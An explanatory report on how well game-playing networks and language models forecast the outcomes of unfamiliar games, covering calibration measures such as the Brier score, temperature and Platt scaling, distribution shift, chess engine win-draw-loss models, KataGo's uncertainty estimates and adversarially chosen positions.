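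OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with two memory settings enabled, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

The score depends on completing levels and on using few actions. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This is strong evidence that a general model can learn to act well in unfamiliar games. But Astra is a general language model whose training was not limited to game self-play, so its success cannot be credited to self-play alone.

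Astra's notes also suggest that it worked out each game anew instead of applying an evaluation from another one. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find paths through a maze, extended the program to handle fights and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Once a player knows the rules, it can calculate the results of its actions without estimating probabilities. The benchmark does not collect estimates of the chance of success at each step, so its scores cannot be used to check calibration.

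### Forecasting the result of a new game

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models directly for evaluations of unfamiliar games. They used 121 two-player grid games, all variants of tic-tac-toe and mostly invented for research. Each model read the rules and predicted the result before any play, 20 times per game. About 20 people per game also read the rules and predicted the result. The researchers also asked how much fun each game would be, but only the predicted results can be checked against a correct answer.

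For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result under perfect play, scored as 1 for a first-player win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They also tested programs that simulate play. In the table, an R² of 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation between games.

| Source of the prediction | R² | Average error | Within 0.5 of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.89 | 0.06 | 91% |
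| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 88% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 83% |
| People | 0.62 | 0.32 | 69% |
| Simulated random play | 0.39 | 0.43 | 57% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 | 0.42 | 60% |

GPT-5's average error was 0.15, or 7.5 percentage points of expected score, which is less than half of people's error. These games are unlikely to have been in its training data, so this result is direct evidence that a model can evaluate some unseen games from their rules. GPT-5 was still wrong by more than 0.5, or 25 percentage points, in about nine of the 78 games. The tree search, which played the new games, made smaller errors than any of the language models.

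The models that reason before answering did much better than those that answer at once. However, Collins and colleagues could read the reasoning of one open model, DeepSeek R1, and found that it seldom simulated actual play. It more often relied on analogies with known games or tried to calculate the result. They also found no clear relation between the length of a model's reasoning and how much a game differed from ordinary tic-tac-toe.

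Models that better predicted perfect play did not always match people's judgements more closely. OpenAI's o3 matched them more closely than the newer GPT-5 did. A game that the first player can always win may be nearly even between beginners who cannot find the winning plan. Collins and colleagues collected people's expectations, not game results, so their study does not test forecasts of actual games between people.

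The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Collins and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to variants of Hex or Othello, or to quite different games. The predictions concern only the start of each game. A model could correctly predict a first-player win and still misjudge many later positions, as AlphaZero did in tic-tac-toe.

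## Setting confidence in a new game

Collins and colleagues could grade forecasts because computers can work out the right answers for small grid games. For most new games, nobody has those answers. To judge how much to trust a network's 90% forecast, a user has to compare its forecasts with the results of games, or look for signs of error if there are no results yet.

### Comparing forecasts with results

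Suppose a network trained on one game rates 100 positions in another game at 90%, and the player to move wins 70 of them. Assume for now that the game has no draws. A standard measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability. If p is the forecast and y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it is the average of

(p − y)²

With the network's forecast of 90%, each win adds 0.01 and each loss adds 0.81. Since 70% of the games were wins, the average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% would have scored 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, the same as the network's forecast.

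A reliability diagram makes the same problem visible. It groups the positions into bins by forecast and plots each bin's share of wins against its average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and the bin in this example lies 20 percentage points below it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may come from very few results.

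Suppose the network also rated 100 positions at 50% and 100 at 10%:

| Forecast | Positions | Won | Brier score of the forecast | Brier score at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| All | 300 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The base rate, or the overall share of wins, is 50%. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, the same as the network. But the network's forecasts are still informative, because positions it rates higher win more often. When one won position and one lost position are picked at random, the won position has the higher forecast in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. Random forecasts would give 50%, and a figure below 50% would mean that the ranking is backwards.

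The Brier score combines ranking and calibration. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, write it as

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25 here, and this is the uncertainty term. Resolution measures how far the bins' actual win rates spread around the base rate, and reliability measures how far the forecasts are from those win rates. Both are 0.027 in the table, so the network's miscalibration cancels the benefit of its ranking. Recalibrating the forecasts to match the actual win rates would remove the reliability term and lower the score from 0.25 to 0.22.

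Many studies instead report the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and win rate, with each bin weighted by its size. In the table it is 13.3 percentage points. Always forecasting the base rate would reduce it to zero, but such forecasts are useless for choosing a move. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, therefore treats calibration error as secondary to its main measures, the Brier score and log loss (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result).

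### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence of the kind in the table needs only one correction. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every forecast by a constant T:

log(q / (1 − q)) = (1/T) · log(p / (1 − p))

where q is the corrected probability. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20 and those of 70% are 0.85, so T has to be about 2.6. The same T turns 10% into 30% and leaves 50% unchanged, which corrects all three bins. A T below 1 would make the forecasts more extreme. For a value v between −1 and 1, the log-odds are log((1 + v)/(1 − v)).

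A sample of 100 games gives only a rough estimate of T. If the results are independent, the standard error of a 70% win rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, which corresponds to a T between 4.9 and 1.7. Any value in that range clearly indicates overconfidence, though the amount varies widely.

Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling, choosing T to minimise log loss on examples kept out of training. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, the method cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that needs about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, overfitted and raised the error to 25.49%. Someone with a few hundred results from a new game should also prefer a simple correction.

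Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the forecasts or move a forecast of 50%. An older method called Platt scaling can do both, because it fits a slope a and a constant b:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b

The constant b matters when the players differ in strength. AlphaZero scored 91.2% against Elmo at shogi, so its 50% forecasts for the start of those games would have needed a b of about 2.3. A negative slope reverses the ranking of positions. Near the end of misère Hex, a slope of −1 might turn a Hex network's wrong values into good ones. The same slope may not work at the start, so the correction needs checking at different stages of the game.

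### Corrections from the old data

Results are plentiful in the source game, but a T fitted there may not suit the target game. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit the correction and those used to test it come from the same distribution. Ovadia and colleagues tested cases where the distributions differ by distorting photographs in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions, but calibration error rose sharply as the distortions grew stronger.

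Studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same pattern with newer networks and other changes in the data:

- *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) fitted T on some subtypes of each image category and tested it on other subtypes. Calibration error on the unseen subtypes fell from 21.7 to 17.8 percentage points in one dataset and from 19.3 to 8.3 in another. On the familiar subtypes, the corrected error was 1.4 points in both.
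- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted T on clear satellite images and tested it on cloudy ones. In one case, the error hardly changed, going from 0.400 to 0.403.
- *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections helped under mild changes but could make calibration worse than no correction under severe ones.

The largest comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), covers 420 networks and eight image tasks with realistic changes, such as new medical scanners or patients from other populations. Averaging several networks was among the most effective methods, and calibrating each network before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. Networks fine-tuned from large general-purpose image models were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But methods that improved calibration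 on the changed data often made it worse on the original data, so no single correction was best for both.

These results carry over to games only in part. Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but changing the stalemate rule can turn a drawn chess position into a win, so in this respect new rules are a harder test than new images. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives two conditions for reweighting old results to match new data. The same input must have the same chance of each outcome in both settings, and every new input must also be possible in the old setting. Changing the rules or the players usually breaks the first condition, and a larger board breaks the second.

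Games also have an advantage over medical images. A computer that knows the rules can play thousands of games and record the results, so a user can often fit the correction on the target game itself.

### Win, draw and loss in chess engines

Chess engines have used such corrections for years. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) at first gave a single value that counted a draw as half a win. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains why its developers replaced this value with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In one example, the engine estimates a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss, for an expected score of 55.7%. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win and an 88.6% chance of a draw has the same expected score, but a player who needs to win would much prefer the first position. With three outcomes, the Brier score sums the squared errors of all three probabilities,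 so it can distinguish between these forecasts.

The probabilities still depend on who is playing. Lc0 (2023) introduced a setting that adjusts them for the players' Elo ratings, the difference between those ratings, and the thinking time, with each doubling of the time counting as 50 Elo points. The user must also enter the network's draw probability for the starting position, which was about 58% for strong networks at the time. The developers illustrate the setting with examples but do not report how well the adjusted probabilities matched results. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) describes a later correction to a fault that had made the adjustment for rating differences too small for networks with high draw rates.

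According to Stockfish's *WDL model*, the developers fit the engine's probabilities to the results of games between its versions. They count wins, draws and losses, grouped by evaluation, move number and the material left on the board, and then fit a curve to these counts. This curve defines the engine's scale, so an evaluation of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning rather than an extra pawn.

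The evaluation alone is not enough to predict the result. According to a Stockfish update reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), an evaluation of +1 is more likely to lead to a win early in the middlegame than late in the endgame. More generally, according to a post in the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a win probability depends on which features of a position the model uses and which positions it was fitted to.

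The score to expect from a given evaluation depends heavily on who is playing. In Stockfish's FAQ, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning in games between equally strong copies of the engine, with 60 seconds each plus 0.6 seconds per move. Nearly all the other games are draws, so the expected score is about 75%. The formula that Schultz and colleagues took from Lichess gives 59% for the same evaluation. A user raises this mismatch in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*. Both figures could be right for different players, because weaker players are less likely to turn a small advantage into a win.

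Stockfish's developers also have to refit the curve as the engine changes. The constant that sets the scale rose only from 377 to 385 in January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026), but fell to 304 in September (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, 2026). A position that had shown +0.78 now shows about +1.00, although the update does not affect how the engine plays. If the scale can shift by a fifth within eight months in the same game, a correction fitted to one game is unlikely to hold in another.

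### A procedure for the target game

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. State whose play the probability describes. It could be the agent against itself, the agent against particular opponents, or perfect play on both sides. Each choice can require a different correction.
2. Collect results from the target game, played by those players. Choose positions in the way they will arise in use, and record the network's raw value before any search as well as the value after search. The two need separate corrections.
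3. Test the ranking. Do this separately for each side and each stage of the game, because a network can appear to rank positions well merely by recognising which side usually wins.
4. If the ranking is useful, fit a temperature, or a slope and a constant, on some of the games. Check the corrected forecasts on the remaining games and compare their Brier score with that of the uncorrected forecasts and that of the base rate.
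5. Where the ranking fails, forecast the base rate. No temperature can turn a random ranking into useful forecasts. If the ranking is reliably backwards, a negative slope may help, but it needs a check on separate games like any other correction.

Positions from one game are not independent, because they all share one result. If the 100 positions in the first example came from 20 games, with five from each, they would contain only 20 separate results. The standard error would then be 10.2 percentage points instead of 4.6. More generally, n positions with k from each game are worth about

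n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results within a game. It is close to 1 when all the forecasts are for the same player. Stockfish's September update used 109 million positions from 2.05 million games, or about 53 per game, so the number of independent results was nearer two million. The same dependence means that all positions from one game have to go into the same part of the data, either for fitting or for checking. Otherwise the check partly reuses results that the correction has already been fitted to.

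Even separate games can be near copies of each other, as in the MicroRTS games against TMA. Varying the starting positions or adding some randomness to the moves helps to avoid this.

### Shrinking towards the base rate

With few results, a bin's observed win rate is too noisy to use directly. A simple remedy is to mix it with the base rate. If a bin has W wins in n independent games and the base rate is b, the estimate is

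(W + m·b) / (n + m)

where m sets how many games' worth of weight the base rate gets. Suppose b is 50% and m is 10. With seven wins in ten games, the estimate is (7 + 5)/20 = 60%. With 70 wins in 100 games it is 68%, and with 700 in 1,000 it is 70%. If there are no results for the bin at all, the estimate is the base rate.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It is the average of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, after updating on the results. Guo and colleagues describe a calibration method that also puts Beta distributions on the win rates of bins, or rather on their equivalent for images. The right m depends on how much the bins' true win rates vary. If their standard deviation around the base rate is s, then

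m = b(1 − b)/s² − 1

For b = 50% and s = 15 percentage points, m is about 10. If the network's forecasts hardly distinguish won positions from lost ones, s is small and m is large, so the estimates stay close to the base rate. A user can estimate s from similar games or choose the m that gives the best Brier score on games left out of the fit.

The base rate also has to come from the target game. If nobody has played that game yet, a plain Monte Carlo tree search can generate some results, since it needs only the rules. Those results reflect how the tree search plays, so they are only a temporary substitute for results between the intended players.

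### Warning signs without results

A user who has no results to compare against can look for evaluations that contradict each other. As in the chess checks, a contradiction means at least one of them is wrong, but evaluations can be consistent and still be wrong.

Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, is the best-tested sign that an evaluation may be unreliable. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to differ where the training data did not determine the answer. In image experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, averages of ten networks were the most accurate and best calibrated under strong distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not have the same effect.

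An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose five networks rate a position at 86%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 94%, and its true expected score is 70%. Their average squared error splits into two parts:

0.0408 = (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.0008

The last term, the spread between the networks, is the only one a user can see, and it accounts for just 2% of the error. Networks trained on the same game under the same rules are likely to share errors. Five good Hex networks could agree on nearly every late position in misère Hex and be wrong every time. Even without a rule change, three separate AlphaZero networks misjudged the same kinds of position in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe.

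Comparing evaluations of mirrored or rotated positions requires only one network. Fluri and colleagues used this check to find Leela's errors in chess. It misses errors that do not depend on the board's orientation. A program that averages its evaluations over all rotations will always pass, however bad the average is. The target game's rules must also have the symmetry being tested, or correct evaluations will fail it.

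Contradictions between the policy and value networks can also reveal errors, as Grupen and colleagues showed in small games. But the two networks share most of their weights and learned from the same games. If networks trained on Hex were used for misère Hex, where connecting loses, the policy network would still give connecting moves a high probability and the value network would still give them a high value, so there would be no contradiction.

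Comparing the raw network with a deep search is more useful after a rule change, because the search applies the new rules. The comparison fails when the effects of those rules appear deeper than the search reaches, as with a stalemate 40 moves away. It also fails when the policy network steers the search away from the winning move, as it did in Nim.

All four checks can pass even when every evaluation favours the wrong player. This could happen early in a large game of misère Hex if separately trained Hex networks give a position similar values, its rotated copies match, the policy network gives the highest probabilities to the moves that the value network rates highest, and the search is too shallow to reach the end of the game. The checks also cannot detect a change of opponent, because none of them uses information about who is playing.

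The checks are therefore better for finding bad evaluations than for approving good ones. Once some results are available, a user can test whether positions with larger disagreements have larger errors. If so, the size of the disagreement can help the user decide when to fall back on the base rate and where more results would be most useful. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* applies a similar idea in self-play by starting extra games from uncertain positions, partly because a single game's result is a noisy guide to a position's value.

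### Uncertainty in the search

Some programs use estimates of their own errors while they play. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, has an output that predicts how far its current value will be from the values its search gives over the next few turns. The documentation of KataGo defines the comparison value at turn t as

(1 − λ) Σ λ^(u − t) · V(u)

where V(u) is the search's value at turn u, the sum runs over the current turn and all later ones, and λ is about 5/6 on a full-size board. The current turn gets 17% of the weight, the next one 14%, and so on. The extra output learns to predict the squared difference between this average and the network's short-term value.

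During a search, KataGo gives less weight to evaluations with a large predicted error. For example, if one evaluation is 0.8 with a weight of 2 and another is 0.2 with a weight of 0.5, their weighted average is 0.68, compared with an unweighted average of 0.5. KataGo's developer reports that the predicted error is low in calm positions, rises during fights and falls once they are resolved. This weighting and another change to the search together added about 50 Elo points over a well-tuned earlier version.

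This is good evidence that the predicted errors are useful for playing Go, but it doesn't test their calibration, because the output is trained on KataGo's own search instead of the final results. If the search misjudges a position for many turns, the network's value can closely match the later search values, and the predicted error will be small.

KataGo also corrects repeated errors during a search. It groups positions by features such as the last two moves and the stones around the latest one. For each group, it calculates the average difference between the network's raw values and the results of deeper search, then subtracts 35% of that difference from the raw values. This gained 30 to 60 Elo points, which suggests that many of the network's errors recur in similar positions. The method needs no finished games, so it might also help in a new game, but only with errors the search is deep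 enough to find.

Averaging evaluations does not cancel the errors they share, which makes the uncertainty of the whole search harder to estimate. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) passes the value network's uncertainty up through the tree. Because all the evaluations come from the same network, the method does not assume that their errors are independent, and instead calculates an upper bound on the uncertainty.

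*A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) tested how much a search improves when it uses information about where its evaluations are unreliable. When the researchers supplied the true uncertainty, their methods clearly beat ordinary tree search. In a new game, nobody can supply the true uncertainty, so the gain depends on how well the network estimates its own errors.

### Positions chosen by an adversary

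Calibration describes an average over a collection of positions. Suppose a network gives the player to move a 90% chance of winning in many positions. In 99% of them that player wins 90.9% of the time, and in the other 1% that player always loses. The overall win rate is 0.99 × 90.9%, or 90%, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But an opponent who can reach the losing 1% in every game will always beat the network, even though the network rates its own chances in those positions at 90%.

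A larger sample of ordinary games doesn't solve this. A sample of 1,000 such positions would contain about ten bad ones, and their losses would look like part of the expected 10%. Guo and colleagues' maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, doesn't help either because the bad positions share a bin with the good ones. Recalibrating would leave the 90% unchanged.

Opponents can look for positions that an agent misjudges and try to steer games into them. Fluri and colleagues showed in chess that a deliberate search finds inconsistent evaluations more often than random sampling does. An agent's own search can have a milder version of this effect because it favours positions the agent overrates, much as OpenAI Five's choice of heroes favoured overrated line-ups.

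To test a network against an adversary, a tester has to let the adversary search for weaknesses, ideally with many attempts against the same fixed agent, and then measure calibration in the resulting games. If the adversary finds no weakness, that is only limited evidence that none exists, because a different adversary might succeed. A program could also keep recalibrating as results come in, lowering its forecasts after a series of losses. That would make later forecasts better calibrated, but it would not help the program recognise or avoid the bad positions.
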